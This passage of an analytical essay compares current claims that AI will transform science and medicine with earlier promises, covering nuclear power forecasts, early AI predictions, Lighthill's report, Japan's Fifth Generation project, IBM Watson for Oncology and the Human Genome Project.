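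Some critics fear that such claims hurry governments into subsidising AI and regulating it lightly. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point out that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the scientists' letter.

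Some of the costs they list are weak evidence. The Commission's own chatbot project will cost about €7 million over three years, which is small for an institution of its size. The nearly €200 million it paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services covers 2020 to 2024, before the speech. The plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years is more serious. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If demand for AI disappoints, Europe could be left with power stations and buildings it does not need.

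The largest sum was also announced before the budget speech. In February 2025, von der Leyen said that the EU aimed to raise €200 billion for AI, with €50 billion from the EU and the rest from companies and investors, as Fortune (2025) reported. She added that "the AI race is far from over". A government can fear losing a race to the United States and China without believing that human-level AI is a year away, so the investment is not clear evidence that the forecast had an effect. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* argues that the Commission responds to this fear mostly by repackaging money from existing programmes. If so, the main harm of the hype is the loss of research that the money would otherwise have funded.

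The evidence on regulation is also mixed. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission responded to growing AI risks in July 2026 with a new enforcement team of 38 people. A government can hire enforcers while loosening the rules they enforce, but one that had simply adopted the industry's point of view would have little reason to hire them.

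The opposite fear is that governments will dismiss the claim as marketing and be unprepared if it is true. The Swedish survey paper similarly considers whether public doubt about transformative AI might lead to too little investment in safety. The worry gained some substance in May 2026, when the Commission was still seeking access to the strongest American models because of security concerns. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos system, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

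In June, US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds. The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026) reports that von der Leyen then appealed for cooperation at a G7 meeting that Amodei also attended. She had publicly accepted the forecast a year earlier, so disbelief can hardly explain the Commission's weak position. To be prepared, the Commission would have needed to secure access to the models and hire people able to test them, but her 2025 speech proposed neither.

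## Nuclear power and early AI: two older promises of rapid change

When von der Leyen changed "some expect" to "we expect", she gave a forecast the authority of her institution. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the 1950s, tried to keep his forecasts separate from his. On 16 September 1954 he told a dinner of American science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he would offer a few as a private person. One was that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Despite this disclaimer, the chairman of the industry's trade association was still complaining almost fifty years later that the phrase had plagued nuclear power from the start.

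### What Strauss promised

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss made predictions about more than electricity. He also expected famine to end, travel to become fast and safe, and people to live far longer "as disease yields" and scientists learn what causes ageing. Apart from the nuclear power, this is quite close to what Amodei promises.

An Atlantic Council article (2018) argues that much of Strauss's forecast has come true, since famines are rarer, travel is faster and health is better. That is fair, although American life expectancy rose by only about nine years between 1954 and 2018. But nuclear power had little to do with these improvements, so they don't show that Strauss was right about its effects.

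Some of Strauss's defenders say he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The AEC had a secret fusion programme that he strongly supported but could not mention. An industry group made this argument in 1980, citing a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son.

Strauss almost certainly meant fission. Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the commission's account, found no support in Strauss's papers for the claim that he meant fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech were about fission reactors and other unclassified work. A few days later, when reporters on a radio programme asked about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range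 prospect.

Wellock also shows that the power industry disliked the phrase. The president of an Ohio electricity company called it a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. This is the bottleneck argument applied to prices. Building a nuclear plant typically accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of generating its electricity, so even if fuel were free and staff unpaid, most of the cost would remain, and the company would still have to pay for power lines.

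Just before the famous line, Strauss passed on another forecast, which few people remember. The AEC's head of reactor development expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years. He was about right. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957, and by the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors in large numbers.

### Official forecasts for the year 2000

Even the estimate of 5 to 15 years was bold at the time. In 1954 the United States had no viable civilian power project, and officials knew that Shippingport had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*).

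The next official forecasts were too low. In 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy to expect about 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor.) The Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) gives the actual figures as 7.0 and 51.8.

Companies ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and forecasters in the early 1970s projected that boom forward. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* gives the AEC's 1972 forecast for the end of the century. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported the lowest case in the AEC's next forecast and a successor agency's 1975 cut to it. In 1979 Congress's auditors, the GAO, used a still lower figure in *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, based on expectations from before that year's accident at Three Mile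 Island.

| Forecast | Capacity expected in 2000 | Multiple of actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts | 8 to 15 |
| AEC, 1974, lowest case | 850 gigawatts | almost 9 |
| Successor agency, 1975, low case | 625 gigawatts | just over 6 |
| GAO, 1979 | 340 gigawatts | about 3.5 |

Actual capacity reached about 100 gigawatts in 1990 and stayed close to that for the rest of the century. The forecasters of 1972 had far more experience of reactors than those of 1962, yet their forecast was much worse because they treated a few years of very rapid growth as normal. Forecasters who extrapolate from AI's recent acceleration may be right, but they run a similar risk.

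### Why the United States built so few reactors

Slower growth in demand explains a large part of the gap. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, electricity companies typically planned for demand to grow by 7 per cent a year, which would have increased it more than sixfold between 1972 and 2000. After the oil embargo of 1973, demand grew by about 2.9 per cent a year, a rate that would slightly more than double it over the same period. If nuclear power had kept the share that the AEC expected, slower growth alone would have cut the lowest 1972 forecast from 825 gigawatts to about 275, still nearly three times what the country built.

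Almost everyone overestimated how much energy demand would grow. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, collected 14 forecasts based on the assumption that energy use would keep growing as it had before the embargo. Their average for American energy use in 2000 was 192 quads (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). Lane thought 120 to 150 more likely. The actual figure was about 99.

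Construction costs explain much of the rest. By Gielecki and Hewlett's figures, plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the first estimate, after adjusting for inflation. Companies raised their estimates, but plants begun ten years later still cost 2.7 times as much as expected. Even estimates made when a plant was 90 per cent complete were typically about 14 per cent too low. Companies had moved to very large reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and most plants were custom-built, so lessons from one were hard to apply to the next.

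*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that reactor cancellations began too early to fit the common explanation, which blames the accident or the regulators' response to it. Companies made about 40 per cent of all cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) reports that by September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that borrow heavily and take a decade to earn anything.

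Regulation did add to costs. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990, and Gielecki and Hewlett attribute much of the increase to safety rules that followed accidents. Some of those rules may have been excessive, but it would be odd to count all of their cost as waste, since those accidents showed that reactors were less safe than the industry had claimed.

### Which obstacles better science could have removed

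Better science could have helped with some of this. Corrosion damaged reactor parts faster than engineers expected. Steam generators designed to last 40 years needed replacing at 11 reactors after an average of about 11 years, at $108 million each time. Better knowledge of materials might have prevented that, and safer designs might have needed fewer changes after Three Mile Island. Builders also started work on many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Today's AI could plausibly help finish a design, though companies could have waited for their own engineers to finish it.

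Science could not have done much about interest rates or the oil embargo. Scientific progress even hurt nuclear power by making appliances and factories more efficient, which reduced demand for new power stations of any kind. Nuclear waste was partly a technical problem and partly a political one. Engineers had to design a store that would isolate it for 10,000 years, but the planned site in Nevada also faced fierce opposition from the state, and it has never opened.

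The best evidence that science was not the main obstacle is that companies and countries with similar technology got very different results. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, doubted that the United States would order more reactors that century. But it also observed that some electricity companies had built them at acceptable cost, in a passage reproduced in Sovietologist's blog post *Office of Technology Assessment on Nuclear Power* (2008). France based its reactors on an American design, standardised them under a state-owned company, and by the 1990s got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. Even there, costs rose, as Koomey and Hultman point out, and electricity never became too cheap to meter, which is what Strauss had promised.

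### Promise and dread in the atomic age

Nine months before Strauss's speech, President Eisenhower had presented the hope and the danger of the atom together. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the United Nations in December 1953, he said he felt obliged to speak "the language of atomic warfare". He proposed that countries give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, and ended with a pledge to help solve "the fearful atomic dilemma" by devoting human inventiveness to life rather than death (Eisenhower, 1953).

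Fear also made the peaceful programme urgent. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the United States did not need the energy at first, but it hurried because it was concerned that other nations would get ahead. American officials now make a similar argument about AI and China.

The danger then grew much faster than the promised benefits. The American arsenal went from roughly 2,000 warheads in 1954 to more than 31,000 in 1967, when nuclear power still supplied less than 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Companies building nuclear power stations had to compete with coal, attract lenders and satisfy the stations' neighbours. Bombs faced none of these obstacles, because the government was the only customer and needed them only to work. The obstacles that delay a technology's benefits may therefore not delay its dangers.

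### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Early AI researchers made predictions that were easier to test than Strauss's. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a talk to specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions. He had written it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and the field's journal published it in January 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In it, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years.

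They had some reason to be confident. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. They assumed that programs would soon solve harder problems.

| Prediction | Position in 1968 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best programs played like modest club players | 1997, in effect |
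| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program had helped to prove a minor new result in algebra | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers had composed music, mostly of interest as an experiment | Disputed, perhaps the 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Some did | Not yet |

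The chess prediction came true 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Deep Blue never held the title, because only people can compete for it, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that barred computers.

They were also wrong about what the victory would mean. In another 1958 paper, written with Cliff Shaw, they said that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could only play chess, and IBM retired it after the match.

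It is harder to say when a computer first proved an important new theorem. The map-colouring proof of 1976 hardly counts, because people devised the argument and the computer only checked cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory searched for about eight days and found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. Mathematicians were impressed, but few would have called the result important outside its field. The AI proofs of 2026, which include the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, were clearly important, although people had posed the questions and a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann proof.

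On the strict reading, Simon and Newell's prediction came true 58 years late. For anyone who funded research in 1958 hoping for a result by 1968, that is no better than being wrong. But a sceptic listing failed AI predictions in 2020 could reasonably have cited this one as an example of what machines cannot do, and would have been mistaken. A missed deadline is good evidence that the forecaster judged the timing badly, but much weaker evidence that the predicted result is impossible.

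Their reasoning deserves less credit than their conclusion. The Logic Theorist followed rules written by hand, but the systems that succeeded in 2026 had learned from enormous amounts of text and practice, using far more computing power than anyone in 1958 could have expected.

### Lighthill's verdict on the field

By the early 1970s, the missed deadlines were beginning to cost researchers funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. His 1973 report concluded that no discoveries in any part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

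Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves by each side means considering about two trillion sequences. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. He was right about the programs of his day, but later programs ignored most of the possibilities, and computers became vastly faster.

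The council then reduced its support for AI research, which survived at only a few British universities. The main loss was the research that people did not do, and nobody can say how much it would have been worth. In 1983 Britain changed course and launched the Alvey Programme, which spent about £350 million of public and private money on advanced computing, partly because Britain feared competition from Japan.

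### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The Japanese government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to spend ten years developing computers that would use many processors at once to reason by logic, and that would converse with people, translate languages and give expert advice. The promise also caused alarm abroad. In a 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might come to dominate computing, and the US military began its own programme, spending about $1 billion on it over the next decade.

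Japan spent roughly $400 million on the project. The researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors and trained many young engineers, so it was not a complete failure. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people needed the special ones, and in 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. Other governments had hurried to match Japan, but the threat they were responding to never appeared. Machines that converse and translate did arrive, about 30 years after the project ended and by a different method.

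### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's promises for Watson were the closest to today's medical promises for AI. Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon presented it as a way to improve cancer care. In 2013 the company announced that MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, would use Watson in a mission "aimed at ending cancer". The project cost about $62 million, and the centre shelved it without using the system to treat patients.

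Watson for Oncology, a separate product, recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Doctors had trained the system largely on a small number of invented cases, which reflected how Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred to treat patients.

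IBM often cited studies of how frequently Watson agreed with doctors, but these studies did not show that patients lived longer. At one hospital in India, Watson agreed with specialists on 93 per cent of breast cancer cases. It could therefore have improved the choice of treatment in at most the other 7 per cent, and it may have been wrong in those.

IBM later stopped selling the product. It had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of that business, reportedly for about $1 billion. Watson had succeeded at a quiz with known answers, but cancer doctors often disagree about the best treatment and may wait years to learn who was right. Today's models are far more capable, so Watson's failure is weak evidence about their abilities. It is better evidence that a company can mistake an impressive demonstration for a medical product.

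### What a list of failures cannot show

The cases here are famous largely because they disappointed people, so they cannot show how often such promises fail. Suppose a critic finds 20 failed promises. The failure rate would be 80 per cent if people made 25 comparable promises in all, but 5 per cent if they made 400, and the critic's list would be the same in both cases.

Enthusiasts can make the opposite list just as easily. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the moon before the end of the decade, and astronauts did so in 1969. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that chips would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, which was roughly right. Pessimists have also been badly wrong. Gielecki and Hewlett note that in 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford foresaw the release of enormous energies from atoms. But in 1933 he called the hope of getting power from atoms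 "moonshine", and nine years later scientists in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction.

To find a failure rate, researchers would have to collect promises without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every dated forecast in a set of journals or company announcements from particular years. They should score only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Scoring forecasts for 2035 in 2026 would count those that came true early but none of the failures, because a forecast cannot fail before its deadline. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat a claim like Amodei's, whose deadline depends on when powerful AI arrives. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if 20 per cent of 30 promises came true, the underlying success rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 38 per cent.

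In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. If that difference still holds, AI companies' forecasts about computers deserve more trust than their forecasts about medicine. Company executives might do worse than Kahn and Wiener, though, because Kahn and Wiener were not selling anything.

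Each promise also needs separate scores for whether the achievement arrived on time and whether it had the predicted effect. Nuclear power arrived roughly when the AEC's head of reactor development expected, but it did not make electricity almost free. A computer became chess champion later than Simon and Newell had predicted, and it taught people less about human thought than they had hoped. The Human Genome Project would also need both scores, because scientists announced the finished sequence two years early but patients had to wait much longer for most of the promised medicine.

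## The Human Genome Project and the promise of genomic medicine

In 1990 scientists in the Human Genome Project set out to read the three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. They finished in about 13, and the American share cost $2.7 billion instead of the planned $3 billion. Reading DNA then became more than 100,000 times cheaper. The project is the closest precedent for the claims about AI and medicine, because the science sped up as promised but most of the cures did not follow on time.

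### What Clinton and Collins promised

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton celebrated the first rough draft of the human genome. He predicted that genome science would transform how doctors diagnose, prevent and treat "most, if not all, human diseases", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000). He also thought it conceivable that his audience's grandchildren would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

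Clinton gave no dates, but at a press briefing that day Francis Collins, who led the public project, predicted that within ten years people could learn which common diseases they were at higher risk of (White House, 2000). He expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Venter was more guarded and warned that the diseases people care about most could take longer.

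Both men used their own work to illustrate the speed-up. Collins had spent about ten years searching for the cystic fibrosis gene, and said a young researcher could now find it in a couple of weeks, about 260 times as fast. Venter had also spent a decade looking for one gene, and said Celera's database would now find it in 15 seconds, or 21 million times as fast. Both figures measure only the speed of finding a gene.

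In a 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a patient of 2010 called John, a young smoker with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests, gets drugs chosen to suit his genes, and gives up smoking after learning that his genes raise his risk of lung cancer. Harvard Magazine (2001) reported that by February 2001 Collins was also making predictions for 2020 and 2030. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian gave more detail on what doctors would be doing by 2020 in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*.

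### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | At the deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for the risk of a dozen conditions | 2010 | On sale, but most predicted little | Valuable for a few powerful genes, such as those behind inherited breast cancer |
| Scientists understand the genetic basis of most diseases | 2010 | No | Yes for thousands of rare diseases, only partly for common ones |
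| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Yes, in jobs and health insurance | Still in force |
| Doctors routinely use genetic tests to choose among many drugs | 2020 | For some drugs, mostly in cancer | Much the same |
| Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Doctors catalogue every tumour's genetic faults and match treatment to them | 2020 | Common for some cancers | More common, but often no treatment matches |
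| A complete transformation in treatment | 2015 to 2020 | For a few cancers and rare diseases | For a few more |
| Health care based on each person's genes, and computer models of human cells | 2030 | Not yet due | Early models exist |

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) scored six of his predictions for 2010 and found it fair to say, with some caveats, that all had come true. But he also called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and said the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Both can be true because the six predictions were fairly easy. One was about a law, and another was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. The blog post *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010) remarks that the latter "isn't exactly a challenge" to predict. The list left out John's personalised prescriptions and the claim that scientists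 would understand most diseases.

In the scenario about John, his family history had already revealed his risk of heart disease, so he hardly needed the test. Joyner and Paneth (2019), a physician and an epidemiologist, add that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 100 times, whereas John's genes raised his risk only sixfold. They cite a pooled analysis of 18 studies that does not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risk.

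By the tenth anniversary, Collins was also less definite about dates. In *A genome story*, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes".

### Cheaper genomes and the treatments that followed

The US genome institute, NHGRI, estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The table lists later costs alongside the main gene-based treatments that US regulators had approved by then. The 2001 and 2022 figures are NHGRI's, as given in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* and *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. The last cost in the table is a claim by the manufacturer Illumina, as reported by Front Line Genomics.

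| Year | Cost of one genome | Gene-based treatments by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | A few targeted cancer drugs, including imatinib for one form of leukaemia |
| 2006 | $14 million | Several more cancer drugs |
| 2015 | Just above $4,000, then below $1,500 by late in the year | The first drugs for the underlying fault in cystic fibrosis, and two PCSK9 drugs for high cholesterol |
| 2022 | $525 | Five gene therapies for inherited diseases, and dozens of targeted cancer drugs |
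| 2024 | $200 | At least a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases |

Between 2001 and 2022, the official cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold, halving about every 14 months. Over roughly the same period, yearly US approvals of new drugs of all kinds only doubled. Even the treatments in the table depended less on the project than they seem to. For example, scientists had known since 1960 about the chromosome fault behind the leukaemia that imatinib treats.

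NHGRI's official cost includes labour, machines and chemicals, but not the work of interpreting the result. If interpreting a genome costs $1,000, even free sequencing would cut the combined 2022 cost by only about a third.

### From a gene to a medicine

Collins and his co-authors expected diabetes to involve five to ten genes, perhaps more. To find such genes, researchers ran genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of thousands of people who have a disease with that of people who don't. Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, describes a large British study from 2007 that covered seven common diseases. The study found 24 places in the genome with strong statistical links to these diseases, but each changed a person's risk only slightly. Researchers then looked for rarer variants with larger effects, but by 2015 they had found very few. They have now linked more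 than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes alone.

If a variant raises someone's risk from 10 to 11 per cent, a doctor will probably give the same advice with or without the test. Combining many variants did not help much at first. BioEdge's *A decade later, human genome yields little success for medicine* describes a Boston study that combined 101 variants linked to heart disease. The combination did not help predict which of about 19,000 women would develop the disease, and asking about family history worked better.

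The small effects of genetic variants are a bigger problem for tests than for drugs. Statins lower cholesterol a great deal by blocking a protein, yet common variants near the gene for that protein change cholesterol only a little. A variant with a small effect can therefore still point to a good drug target, if researchers can work out what its link to the trait means.

Turning a genetic link to disease into a drug is often difficult, because most of the variants involved lie outside genes, in DNA that helps to control them. Researchers must find out which gene a variant affects, in which cells, and whether patients would benefit from more or less of the protein that gene makes. In 2007 they linked variants within a gene called FTO to obesity. It took until 2014 and 2015 to show that these variants probably act through two other genes some distance away. Even when researchers know the right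 protein, they may not be able to make a molecule that reaches it safely.

Even a drug with a good target still has to go through trials. In 2003 researchers found that mutations in a gene called PCSK9 caused very high cholesterol in some French families. Others soon showed that people born with a broken copy of the gene had low cholesterol and far fewer heart attacks, and otherwise seemed healthy. This was about as much evidence as anyone could hope for before a trial, but the first drugs to block PCSK9 reached patients only in 2015. A trial with more than 27,000 patients took until 2017 to confirm that one of them prevented heart attacks. Joyner and Paneth point out that the first clue came from families with rare mutations rather than from a genome-wide study.

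### What patients have gained

The PCSK9 drugs are the clearest gain for a common disease. The prediction about tumours was more accurate for testing than for treatment. Doctors now routinely test lung tumours for mutations, and drugs such as gefitinib and erlotinib work mainly in patients whose tumours have a particular mutation. But Joyner and Paneth cite a randomised trial in which patients whose treatment was based on tumour sequencing did no better than those treated conventionally. In a 2026 opinion piece carried by ArcaMax, the cancer doctor Omar Abdel-Wahab says doctors "get information we don't know what to do with all the time".

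Families with rare diseases have gained most from better diagnosis. Sturdy reports that a British study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders found a genetic cause in about 40 per cent of them. A diagnosis can end years of tests, but it often does not lead to treatment. Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician who has worked at a hospital for rare childhood diseases, says that 95 per cent of these diseases have no cure (Chan 2026, *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*).

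Gene therapies help a small number of patients a great deal, often at a price of more than $2 million each. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for his mutation. He received the first dose only about six months after diagnosis, partly because regulators reviewed the request within a week. A treatment can therefore reach one dying child with no alternative very quickly, but a drug for millions of people with high blood pressure needs far more evidence of safety.

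Genetics has also improved the odds of approval for drugs in general. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval as those without it. This raises the success rate, the figure that optimists about AI rely on most, but only for some drugs.

As hopes for progress against common diseases faded, British policymakers, by Sturdy's account, turned to cancer and rare diseases and increasingly promised jobs and investment as well as cures. Such economic promises can be kept even if few patients get better. The 100,000 Genomes Project, launched in 2012, was meant to build a British industry as well as to help patients.

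### Fifty-five years of promised cures

The genome promises followed earlier ones about cancer. In 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act. The law set no date, but campaigners had called for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Less smoking and earlier detection explain much of the fall, along with better treatment.

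In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He meant that people would live with cancer as a manageable disease, not that nobody would get it. Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. A single drug takes about 12 years to reach patients, so to meet the goal, companies would have needed to be working on nearly all the necessary drugs already in 2003.

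In 2016 Chan and her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $3 billion over ten years to help cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. This was a safer date, because few of the adults who heard the pledge will be alive to check it. Managing a disease is also a much weaker goal than curing it. The money was modest for the aim, averaging $300 million a year, or about 1 per cent of what the US government was spending on medical research. In 2026 Chan put her hopes in AI models of cells, and she now expects cures much sooner.

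*Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026), an essay about this pattern, borrows Clinton's phrase. Jeffrey Reid wrote it after Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May. He co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, part of the drug company Regeneron, which has sequenced the genes of nearly three million people to find drug targets. He argues that respected institutions have promised for 55 years to cure everything, and that none has delivered, though most made real, if mundane, progress.

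Reid contrasts this with his own centre's founding announcement, which promised only to use genetics to define disease targets and improve drug development. He calls these "verbs you can audit". The centre has since contributed more than 40 targets and treatment programmes, including work behind a drug, approved by US regulators in 2021, for an inherited form of high cholesterol. He blames incentives rather than dishonesty for others' grander promises.

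Reid's advice on wording is sensible, but even a small gain would fulfil a promise to "improve" something. He worked for a company with its own approach to finding drugs, so he is not a neutral judge of Isomorphic. His list includes only failures, so we can't tell from it how often such promises fail.

### Could more intelligence have closed the gap?

Sceptics conclude that a much faster tool does not necessarily speed up medical progress. Joyner and Paneth found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. They argue that common diseases depend heavily on how people live, so researchers were wrong to focus on the genome. If they are right, AI that analyses genomes better will not improve health much either.

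Life expectancy is a harsh test, however, because deaths from opioids and obesity could hide a medical improvement. Joyner and Paneth also judged the new cystic fibrosis drugs too early. In January 2019 they wrote that the drugs had modest effects. That October, US regulators approved a combination that greatly improves breathing and suits about 90 per cent of patients.

Optimists accept that medicine has lagged behind but draw the opposite conclusion, that scientists had the data but not enough intelligence to use them. Markov Bio, a start-up, argued in a 2022 essay that researchers limit themselves to explanations a person can understand, whereas machine learning could find ways to control cells without such explanations. *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (Greka, 2026) argues that choosing drug targets is the main constraint and that AI could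 ease it by predicting how cells respond to disease.

Some early evidence supports this view. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, predicts what a single mutation does, including in the DNA that controls genes. But any two people's genomes differ at millions of points. A researcher quoted by The New York Times (2026) calls predicting the combined effect of these differences "a much, much harder problem", and the one that matters for health care.

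The histories of two drugs show roughly how much time better thinking could have saved. Scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 and began human trials of the first drug to treat the underlying fault in 2006, and regulators approved it in 2012. If AI had cut those first 17 years to a tenth, patients would have had the drug after about 8 years instead of 23. For a drug targeting PCSK9, the work before trials and the trials themselves each took about six years, so the same speedup would have cut 12 years to between 6 and 7. These estimates are generous to AI, because much of the early work was testing compounds on living cells. The optimists are right that a lack of insight delayed treatment by many years, but even on these assumptions the two drugs would have arrived only about two to three times as fast.
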